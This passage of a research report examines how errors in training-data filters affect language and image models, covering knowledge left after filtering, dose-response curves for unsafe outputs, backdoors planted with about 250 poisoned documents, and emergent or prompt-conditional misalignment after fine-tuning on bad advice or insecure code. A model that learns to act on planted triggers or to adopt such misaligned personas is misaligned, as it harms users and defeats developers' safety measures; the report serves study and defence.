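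These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. Larger models in the series also trained on proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore means the filtered model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond the trained models.

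In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) got a similar result for document filtering. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia without its biology articles. It predicted biology text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 5% of the computation, a slowdown of about 20-fold. When they also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, the slowdown rose only to about 25-fold.

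Loss also depends on how familiar a model is with the vocabulary and style of medical papers, so a large slowdown may overstate how many facts are missing. *DETER* repeated the comparison in models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. The largest document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens (roughly the length of a novel) of further training on medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on them.

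Tests of medical knowledge show that filtering removed facts as well. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The researchers also asked chatbot versions of their models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of at least ten, while document filtering reduced it less. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*. The document-filtered model also named contaminated food, but listed *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and fungal toxins among the causes.

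### Why the filter with the lower F1 score worked better

The token classifier had a lower F1 score on web pages than the document classifier (0.894 versus 0.941), yet token filtering reduced medical knowledge more at every model size. The two scores aren't comparable, because one is calculated over tokens and the other over pages, and their reference labels came from different sources. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the pages, while the token labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, some of which respond to medical text.

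A document filter has to keep or remove each page as a whole, but about 77% of pages had at least some medical text, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages, so at least 59% of all pages passed the filter with some medical text in them, and at least 19% passed even though they were more than a tenth medical. Many of these pages would not count as misses, because the page as a whole was about something else.

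Even a perfect document classifier would have this problem. Suppose all pages are equally long and the classifier flags 18% of them. Half the text on the flagged pages is medical, as is 3% of the text on the rest. Filtering then removes medical tokens equal to 9% of the corpus and leaves another 2.5% behind. Counted in tokens, the classifier's sensitivity is 79%, its precision is 50% and its F1 score is 0.61, far below the token classifier's 0.894.

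F1 scores are more informative when the classifiers being compared do the same task. Rathi and Radford compared several token classifiers, each set to remove 20% of tokens, and found that the more accurate ones made better filters.

### Flipping labels at random

Rathi and Radford also made their token filter worse on purpose. They took the labels from their best classifier and flipped each one, from medical to non-medical or the reverse, with a fixed probability. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data, and repeated this with different flip rates.

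The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. After flipping, a label is right if the classifier was right and the label stayed the same, or if the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it. With classifier accuracy *a* and flip rate *r*:

error rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

At 89% accuracy, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%.

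The slowdown fell sharply with the first small increases in error and then levelled off, following a power law. In a power law, each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor. Going from 11% to 22% would therefore reduce the slowdown by the same proportion as going from 22% to 44%, with half as many extra errors. A developer would gain more from correcting a given number of errors in a good filter than in a poor one.

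Random flips create both false negatives and false positives. If 5% of the labels from the hypothetical filter in the first section were flipped, its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 86% and its specificity from 95% to 90.5%. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, although the model learns medicine only from the missed tokens.

While testing an alternative to filtering, Shilov and colleagues varied only the filter's misses. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the material to filter out and letting a chosen share of the Spanish stories through. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few stories got past the filter. A language may be unusually easy to learn from a few examples, because every story uses much of the same grammar and vocabulary.

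Unwanted text does far less damage when it contains nothing to learn. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added random tokens to a training set. Even when these made up 20% of the data, loss on clean text rose by only about 1%.

The model also retains much of what it learns before filtering starts. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective.

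### Scattered and clustered misses

Real filters make systematic mistakes. They may miss most forum posts, for example, or most documents about one virus. The flipping experiment could understate the effect of such errors, because a random flip usually exposes one medical token whose neighbours are still filtered out, while a real miss may let through a full explanation of a procedure.

The effect of clustering also depends on how often a model has to see a fact to learn it. Suppose 1,000 dangerous facts each appear in 100 different documents, and a filter misses 5% of them. If the misses are random, about five documents remain for each fact. If they are completely clustered, all 100 documents remain for 50 of the facts and none for the other 950.

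| Documents needed to learn a fact | Facts learned with random misses | Facts learned with clustered misses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | about 960 | 50 |
| 10 | about 28 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 50 |

If a model can learn a fact from a couple of documents, it learns more from random misses than from clustered ones, so the flipping experiment would overstate the effect of clustered errors. If the model needs many documents, the experiment would understate that effect. Clustered misses might also be more dangerous than the number of facts learned suggests, because they could leave one topic fully covered in the training data. An average score across the whole subject would barely reflect this.

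Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that models can fail to learn facts they have seen many times (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*). They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. A 410-million-parameter model remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the data, but its accuracy jumped to 80% when they made up 40%. At 20%, it still remembered almost nothing after seeing each biography about 200 times.

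Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A model reduces its overall loss most by storing whatever helps it predict the most text, so a rare fact may not be worth the space. They expect the jump to be less visible in real collections, where different facts have different thresholds. The invented details were also arbitrary, whereas scientific knowledge is more connected, so a model may be able to work out some of it from related material.

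### How much weapons knowledge remained

Chen and colleagues tested their filtered model on multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered its accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained (5.8 of 8.7 points).

If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, these scores mean that it knew about 12% of the answers without filtering and 8% with it. It had little knowledge to lose, so the result may not hold for a model that knew most of the answers. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each score. If these margins are standard errors, the reduction in known answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

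The classifier's F1 score of 0.94 on synthetic documents did little to indicate that so much knowledge would remain, even though the harmful documents contained answers to questions from WMDP, which Chen and colleagues also used to test the trained model.

The remaining knowledge didn't necessarily come from documents the filter missed. A model can answer some of the questions using ordinary chemistry and biology, which the filter was supposed to keep, and others using clues in the answer options.

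Chen and colleagues also tried removing documents that mentioned anything on a list of dangerous agents and other terms, in addition to those the classifier flagged. This did not consistently improve the balance between losing weapons knowledge and keeping ordinary science. Missed documents containing the listed terms were therefore probably not the main source of the model's weapons knowledge, but documents that describe the same things in other words could have been.

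### Do larger models learn more from what a filter misses?

Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports a favourable trend for filtering up to 5 billion parameters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues saw the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). Removing viral proteins from the training data had a larger effect on the models' knowledge of those proteins as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

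Larger models can learn from rarer examples. Gu and colleagues estimated how often a fact had to appear before a model learned it, and found that this minimum frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of about 1.15. A model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. By the same relation, if a filter removed 90% of the documents that contain a fact, a model about seven times as large could still learn it from the rest.

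Larger models also train on more text. OpenAI lists 10 trillion or more training tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If 0.1% of those were target material that the filter missed, the model would train on at least 10 billion tokens of it. That is more than a quarter of all the text that Rathi and Radford's largest model would have trained on at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Filtering can become more effective as measured by the slowdown even while the filtered model learns more of the dangerous material. The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so it can rise because the unfiltered model improves faster. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins, using the correlation between predictions and laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest models, this correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering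 and by 0.071 with it, so the filtered model got better at the task even as the gap widened.

Missed items probably contributed little to that improvement. Maiwald and colleagues removed proteins using labels from a biological database, which should leave fewer errors than a classifier reading web pages. The filtered models may have improved mostly by learning general rules from the remaining proteins. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how a filter's mistakes would affect a larger model.

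Whether filtering appears to affect larger models more also depends on the measure. In *DETER*, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.39 in the smallest model and 1.27 in the largest, with no clear trend in between. A constant gap in loss can still mean a growing slowdown, because larger models need a bigger increase in computation for the same improvement in loss.

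Rathi and Radford themselves warn that the trend could reverse, because sufficiently large models might learn dangerous capabilities from a few examples that slip through. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats as unresolved whether larger models need more extensive filtering. The flipping experiment used models of up to 521 million parameters, so it can't show whether the same error rate would do more damage in a model hundreds of times that size.

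## How much missed material does it take to change a model's behaviour?

Missed documents can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. How much its behaviour changes depends on the shape of the dose-response curve, which relates the amount of target material left in the training data to a measurable behaviour, such as the share of outputs that are unsafe. If the curve is a straight line, every missed document does equal harm. If it is flat up to some threshold, misses below the threshold do no harm. If it climbs steeply and then levels off, a filter can remove most of the target material and still leave much of its effect.

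### Seven training sets

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured such a curve for a model that generates images from written prompts. They started with 7.94 million captioned images generated by other models. LlavaGuard, a classifier that recognises nine kinds of unsafe image, including violence, nudity and self-harm, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. The researchers built seven training sets with different numbers and shares of flagged images, and trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on each.

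Each model generated 10,000 images for the test, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. The last column shows how many of the 10,000 images LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Images in training set | Unsafe images | Dose | Unsafe outputs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% |
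| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

In the first four rows, unsafe outputs rose with every increase in dose, but the last increase, from 5% to 9.6%, added less than one point. The researchers reached those two doses by adding copies of the original 96,000 images.

LlavaGuard and three other classifiers gave different estimates of how many outputs were unsafe, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% for the model trained without flagged images. But all four classified more outputs as unsafe when 1.2% of the training images were flagged than when none were, and more still at 5%.

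The difference in unsafe outputs between the 0% and 1.2% doses is also larger than the variation between training runs. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models at each dose and generated five sets of images from each model. Unsafe outputs averaged 17.7% without flagged images and 21.8% with them. The published table repeats its first row as its first column for both doses, which looks like a copying error, but the results for the two doses don't overlap even when the repeated figures are excluded. A model with three times as many parameters gave similar results, with 16.3% unsafe outputs at 0% and 19.7% at 1.2%.

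Almost all of the effect came from the adversarial prompts. With safe prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe at every dose. With adversarial prompts, the figure rose from 18.3% at a 0% dose to 29.2% at a 9.6% dose. A developer who tested only safe prompts would have concluded that the contamination had no effect.

### Why the last misses can cost the most

Cutting the share of unsafe images in the training data from 9.6% to 1.2% means removing about 733,000 images, counting copies. This lowers the rate of unsafe outputs by 5.8 percentage points, or 0.8 points per 100,000 images removed. Removing the last 96,000 unsafe images lowers the rate by another 4.0 points, or 4.2 points per 100,000. A filter that stopped at 1.2% would therefore remove 87% of the contamination but only 59% of its effect.

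Friedrich and colleagues summarised their results with a Hill curve, which pharmacologists use for drugs whose effect levels off. With the dose *d* in per cent, the fitted curve is:

extra unsafe outputs (in percentage points) = 10.6 × *d*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *d*^1.16)

Half of the maximum effect occurs at a dose of 1.2%, which is also the share in the original collection. By this formula, halving the dose from 10% to 5% reduces unsafe outputs by 0.9 points. Halving it from 1% to 0.5% reduces them by 1.9 points, even though it removes only a tenth as many images.

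The lowest dose above zero was 0.6%, in an extra model tested on 4,000 of the prompts. The rate of unsafe outputs on these prompts was 15.6% at a dose of 0%, 18.4% at 0.6% and 20.0% at 1.2%. The first 0.6% added 2.7 points and the next 0.6% added 1.6, though chance could explain the difference between the two steps. No model had a dose between 0% and 0.6%, so the shape of the curve in that range is a guess.

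There is no general reason why the curve has to be steep near zero. Suppose the damage follows a power law:

damage = *C* × *d*^*a*

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a language model predicts clean text as the corrupted share of its training data grows. The damage roughly followed a power law, with a non-integer exponent *a* that varied with model size and length of training. Removing the last few corrupted examples that a classifier missed reduces the damage most per example if *a* is below 1, and least if it is above 1.

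They also proved that under smooth conditions the exponent should be 2. A small corrupted share *d* moves the model's parameters away from the best setting for clean text by a distance proportional to *d*. Near that setting, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so cutting contamination tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold.

To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, and a number *q* describes how rare they are. If the training examples grow in proportion to the model's parameters, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2), which is always below 1. If examples far outnumber parameters, the exponent is 2 − 2/*q*. With *q* at 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so the last remaining misses would matter most in the first case and least in the second. This work concerns the general quality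 of a model's predictions, and harmful behaviour may follow a different rule, but it is a reason not to assume that the curve for images holds for every model.

### What remains at a dose of zero

The model trained without flagged images still gave unsafe outputs 16.6% of the time, possibly in part because LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged. This removed another 14.7% of the supposedly safe images, but a model trained on the rest still gave unsafe outputs 13.6% of the time. When both training sets had 769,000 images, the stricter filtering lowered the rate from 15.3% to 13.8%.

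The missed images therefore seem to explain between 1.5 and 3 points. Friedrich and colleagues found that a majority of the three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the images LlavaGuard had passed, and they argue that this is far too few to account for the remaining unsafe outputs. They are probably right about most of those outputs, but on their curve, a dose of about 1% unsafe images adds around 4 points, so a small number of missed images could well explain a 3-point drop.

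The same 1.0%, about 80,000 images, also affects how to read the curve. If the majority was right about these images, and LlavaGuard was right about the 96,000 it flagged, LlavaGuard's sensitivity was about 54%. The doses of 0% and 1.2% would then have been about 1.0% and 2.2%, and the experiment would not have tested any dose below about 1.0%. Some of the disagreement may instead reflect different definitions of "unsafe".

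Most of the remaining unsafe outputs probably come from the model's ability to combine harmless elements into an unsafe image. Filtering can't remove this ability without removing the elements. Friedrich and colleagues had more success with the text encoder, which interprets the prompt. When they trained the model with an encoder designed to suppress unsafe concepts, unsafe outputs fell to 9.6%. Replacing the synthetic images with photographs and other pictures from the web, filtered by LlavaGuard, raised the rate to 23.1%.

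Later training can also undo much of the benefit of removing the last unsafe images. The researchers fine-tuned their models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe. Unsafe outputs rose to 25.3% in the model with a dose of 0% and to 26.6% in the one with a dose of 1.2%, so the gap between them shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3.

### Share or number?

Friedrich and colleagues used two of their smaller training sets to test whether the number of unsafe images matters, rather than their share of the data. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the training set had 7.94 million images, and 26.2% when it had 1 million. Cutting the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,100 while keeping their share at 1.2% made no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that the share matters and the number does not, at least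 for training sets of a million images or more. With only 100,000 images, the rate of unsafe outputs was higher at the same share, perhaps because the set had too little variety.

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. Every model trained on 25.6 million images in total, counting repeats, so images in smaller sets were repeated more often. The model trained on a set of 1 million images had about 2.5 million exposures to unsafe images, compared with 310,000 for the model trained on 7.94 million. To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of repeated exposure, the researchers trained the model with a dose of 0.6% for twice as long. Doubling its exposure barely changed the rate of unsafe outputs, which went from 18.4% to 18.8%. This supports their conclusion, although it is a single training run.

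A language model's behaviour can depend more on the number of planted examples in its training data than on their share of that data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only in response to a particular cue. About 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The results were similar across model sizes, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which reduced the planted share from 0.0035% of the tokens to 0.00016%. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

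One hypothesis would reconcile these findings: the share governs broad tendencies, and the number governs rare, distinctive associations. A model learns to imitate whatever usually follows in a given context. If the training data contains *h* harmful and *c* harmless continuations of that context, a model that imitates the data well will produce a harmful one at a rate of:

*h* / (*h* + *c*)

For a broad context, such as a request for a picture of people at a party, harmless examples are plentiful and increase with the size of the dataset. They compete with the harmful examples, so the rate depends on the share of examples that are harmful. If a distinctive cue appears only in harmful documents, *c* is zero and the rate is 100% regardless of the size of the rest of the dataset, provided that the model has seen the cue often enough to learn it. Whether it has depends on the number of harmful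 documents that contain the cue.

The hypothesis remains untested because none of these studies examined both kinds of behaviour in the same model. The studies also differ in medium, and Souly and colleagues caution that they examined only a narrow set of behaviours. The invented biographies in the previous section don't neatly fit the hypothesis. They were distinctive too, yet Gu and colleagues found that about 200 repetitions of each weren't always enough for a model to learn them.

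*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that, in fine-tuning sets of a fixed size, a planted behaviour became more common and then less common as the share of planted examples grew. One model trained only on planted examples never showed the behaviour. This may be because clean examples give the model a contrast that helps it learn when the behaviour applies. When there were few planted examples, however, too much clean data weakened the behaviour. Neither the share nor the number of planted examples would have predicted these results on its own.

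Developers of big models need to know whether the effect depends on the number of missed documents or on their share of the corpus, because the number grows with the corpus even when the share does not. By the most favourable of the earlier estimates, the *Deep Ignorance* word list missed about 72,000 documents, which is only 0.019% of the kept data but 288 times the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because the planted documents all taught the same response to the same cue, while a filter's misses cover many subjects. The number would matter most if the filter consistently missed one unusual kind of document.

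### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on wrong advice has the same effect. A model fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

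Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were subtly wrong. For code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure, and even then the effect was mild.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on the same model, also with 6,000 examples, covering code, finance, health and law. The paper reports its results inconsistently. Its conclusion describes a dramatic loss of safety when 10% of the data is wrong, but its plots show noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% is wrong, and none for code. The abstract agrees with the plots, reporting that 10% to 25% of wrong data harmed the model's performance at the task but not its morals. The plots deserve more weight because they are closer to the measurements.

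The higher threshold may partly come from how Ouyang and colleagues tested their models. They used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer, so a model that would otherwise answer maliciously one time in ten could pass perfectly.

A threshold can reflect the limits of the test as much as a change in the model. Wang and colleagues also examined their models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens. They found a feature that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters and called it the "toxic persona". Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in the test.

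*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a model that showed a threshold only when its reasoning was switched on. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice with various shares of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning on, the model behaved no worse at a share of 75% than a model trained only on correct advice, and a change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share grew. Even filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide some of the change, so part of the protection came from having the phase at all. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have wrongly concluded that there was a threshold between 75% and 90%.

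### Misbehaviour that depends on the context

Mixing bad examples with good ones can also confine misbehaviour to certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but it gave some when the researchers added a maritime theme to the questions. For instance, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, and none were when the user was bored on a road trip.

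They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows how often the resulting models gave misaligned answers when a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) told them to format their answers as Python code.

| Insecure code in the fine-tuning data | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the system prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every share of insecure code up to 90%. A standard test would have found almost nothing, but with a coding prompt, most of the effect was present at 20%. For GPT-4o, raising the share from 20% to 90% added less than 3 points, so this curve levels off much like the one for images. Some misalignment was detectable when 5% of the data was insecure code.

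Further training on good data helped but didn't remove the problem completely. Wang and colleagues reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it still gave them 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt.

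These results fit the hypothesis about share and number. In the recipe experiment, 20% of all recipes were poisonous, including every fish recipe. The harmless recipes could counteract a general tendency to give bad advice, but none of them showed the model a safe answer about fish.

### Some examples matter more than others

So far every missed item has counted equally. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that this can be misleading. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an openly available language model, on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then estimated each example's influence by comparing how it changes the model's parameters with the changes that make misaligned answers more likely. To check the estimates, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model.

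| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing some bad advice can make a model worse if the remaining advice is more influential on average. But a model trained only on the examples with little influence still became misaligned.

A harmfulness score only partly identifies the examples that most affect a model's behaviour. When the researchers repeated the test with WildGuard, a guard model, removing the 20% of examples it scored as most harmful didn't significantly change the rate of misaligned answers. In another experiment, where half the advice was good and half was bad, WildGuard gave a bad example a higher score than a good one 99.98% of the time. The influence scores did so only 92% of the time, but they worked at least as well for choosing what to remove.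 Sensitivity counts every miss equally, so it can't show whether a filter misses the examples that affect behaviour most.

Nobody has found a simple description of the influential examples. Paulo and colleagues found that influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlation was moderate. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares four kinds of fine-tuning data in Qwen2.5 and ranks them by how explicit the harm is. Insecure code, the least explicit, caused almost no broad misalignment. Bad medical advice caused the most, at 21.7%, followed by risky financial advice at 13.9%. Advice on extreme sports was the most explicit but reached only 6.4%. Four datasets that differ in many other ways can't establish what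 makes data influential, but these results rule out a simple rule that more explicit harm has a larger effect.

The influential examples also differ between models. When Paulo and colleagues used influence scores from one model to filter the data for another, the scores generally worked less well, and for some pairs of models the rankings were negatively correlated. A developer therefore can't simply compile a list of the most dangerous examples for one model and reuse it for another.

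The effect also differed between categories in the image experiments. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images and nudity made up 27.9%. Yet adding unsafe images at a dose of 1.2% raised the rate of weapon images in the output by 0.8 percentage points and the rate of nudity by 1.8 points. On these figures, a filter that tends to miss nudity would do more damage than one that misses as many weapon images.

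Paulo and colleagues also found that training a model only on a random 5% of their bad advice, about 300 examples, produced roughly the full effect, while a random 1% was not enough. When Wang and colleagues mixed 300 bad examples with 5,700 good ones, the model gave no misaligned answers. The two studies used different models and advice, but the contrast suggests that good data can suppress a broad tendency even when the number of bad examples is the same.

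### Comparing these doses with what a filter leaves

The hypothetical filter from the first section multiplies the odds of harm by about 0.105. We can work backwards from this to find how contaminated the data would have to be before filtering to leave each of these doses.

| Study | Behaviour | Training stage | Smallest share reported to have an effect | Share needed before filtering |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
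| Souly and colleagues | Response to a planted cue | Pretraining | 0.00016% | 0.0015% |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Unsafe images, mostly under adversarial prompts | Pretraining | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Misaligned answers under a coding prompt | Fine-tuning | 5% | 33% |
| Wang and colleagues | Misaligned answers after wrong health advice | Fine-tuning | 25% | 76% |
| Wang and colleagues | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Fine-tuning | 75% | 97% |

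A filter of this quality should normally keep the harmful share of fine-tuning data well below the level at which Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment, because few developers would start with data that is 76% harmful. Even reaching the 5% that produced misalignment under a coding prompt would require data that was one-third harmful before filtering. But these are only the lowest shares at which researchers noticed an effect, and they did not show that smaller shares have none.

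In pretraining, the *Deep Ignorance* word list would have left more than 0.6% of the corpus as target material only if its sensitivity on web text was below about 63%. That is possible, since nobody has measured its sensitivity there, but it would be much worse than in the tests. The 0.6% figure also comes from images, and the dose that would change a language model's general behaviour through pretraining could be higher or lower. The fine-tuning thresholds are a poor substitute, because a few thousand examples at the end of training can shift a model in ways that the same share of a web corpus might not.

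A low average contamination rate across a dataset can also hide a high rate in one part of it. Suppose a filter misses 300 harmful examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000, leaving 0.3% contamination. If they are scattered, harmless examples will outnumber them in almost every context. But if all 300 are among 400 examples in a format the filter classifies poorly, 75% of the examples in that format are harmful. The recipe experiment suggests that a model could then behave well in general but badly whenever a prompt resembles that format, although 0.3% is a far lower share than Dubiński and colleagues tested.

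## What does a model lose when harmless text is removed?

When a filter removes harmless documents by mistake, how much the model loses depends on what remains. If the filter removes one of a thousand similar news reports, the model can learn almost everything in it from the others. If it removes most of the text about a subject or in a dialect, the rest of the corpus may not make up for what was removed.

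### General ability

The *Deep Ignorance* word list removed about 30 million harmless documents, yet most benchmark scores hardly changed. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested much larger cuts in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained models on C4, a collection of English web pages, after filtering it with Perspective API, a classifier for rude or abusive comments that scores each text by the probability that it is toxic. They removed documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus respectively.

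Almost all the documents the filters removed were probably harmless. Only about 0.6% of C4 documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher, so even with the mildest filter, about 96% of the removed documents were more likely to be harmless than toxic.

The table shows each model's loss on three kinds of text (lower is better). The last row shows a smaller model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

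| Parameters | Documents kept | Loss on text scoring below 0.1 | Loss on text scoring 0.5 or higher | Loss on Wikipedia articles |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.4 billion | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 1.4 billion | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 1.4 billion | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 1.4 billion | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 417 million | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

The filter was meant to raise loss on toxic text, and it did so by a large amount. Removing 43% of the documents raised loss on the least toxic text by only 0.02, compared with a difference of 0.25 between the large and small unfiltered models. This comparison makes the filter look better than it is, because the least toxic text is the kind it kept. On Wikipedia articles, the same filter raised loss by 0.10, about a third of the difference between the two model sizes. With only 22% of the documents left, the large model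 performed roughly as well overall as the small one. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Even text that looks worthless can improve a model that is large enough and trains for long enough. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions of it. Three filters each applied a single rule, such as keeping only English text, and left 28% to 50% of the tokens. A fourth combined these and similar rules and left 13%. The fifth also removed duplicates and used a classifier to select high-quality pages, which left 2.1%.

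Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text.

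Adding documents with their words in random order to the training data improved a 330-million-parameter model, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as normal text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", so it can help a model connect the two.

These experiments tested quality filters, not safety filters. They measured how well models predicted ordinary text, not whether the models had learned anything dangerous. The advantage of unfiltered text also depends on a great deal of computation. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before the unfiltered text gave better results than the fourth filter, and about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the unfiltered text would give better results at about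 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, from 2025.

The need for so much computation may explain why another study found that quality filters helped. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, another public corpus. Removing low-quality documents improved the models' performance even though it left less training text. Both corpora are far larger than the samples Mohri and colleagues used, so a model of this size would probably need many passes before the rejected text became useful. Removing toxic documents, by contrast, made the models produce less toxic text but perform worse on other tasks.

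Most safety filters remove much less text than these quality filters. The *Deep Ignorance* list removed 8% of documents, and a developer could replace that amount of text by repeating some of the remaining documents. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefit of repeating data declined only after about four passes. But repetition can't restore a subject that the filter has largely removed.

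### Knowledge close to the target

False positives are concentrated among documents that resemble the target material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering out medical tokens slightly lowered scores in biology but not in more distant subjects. A filter can also remove more text from some periods than from others. The *Deep Ignorance* filters removed some ordinary articles that merely mentioned the pandemic, so a model might learn less about the pandemic years in general.

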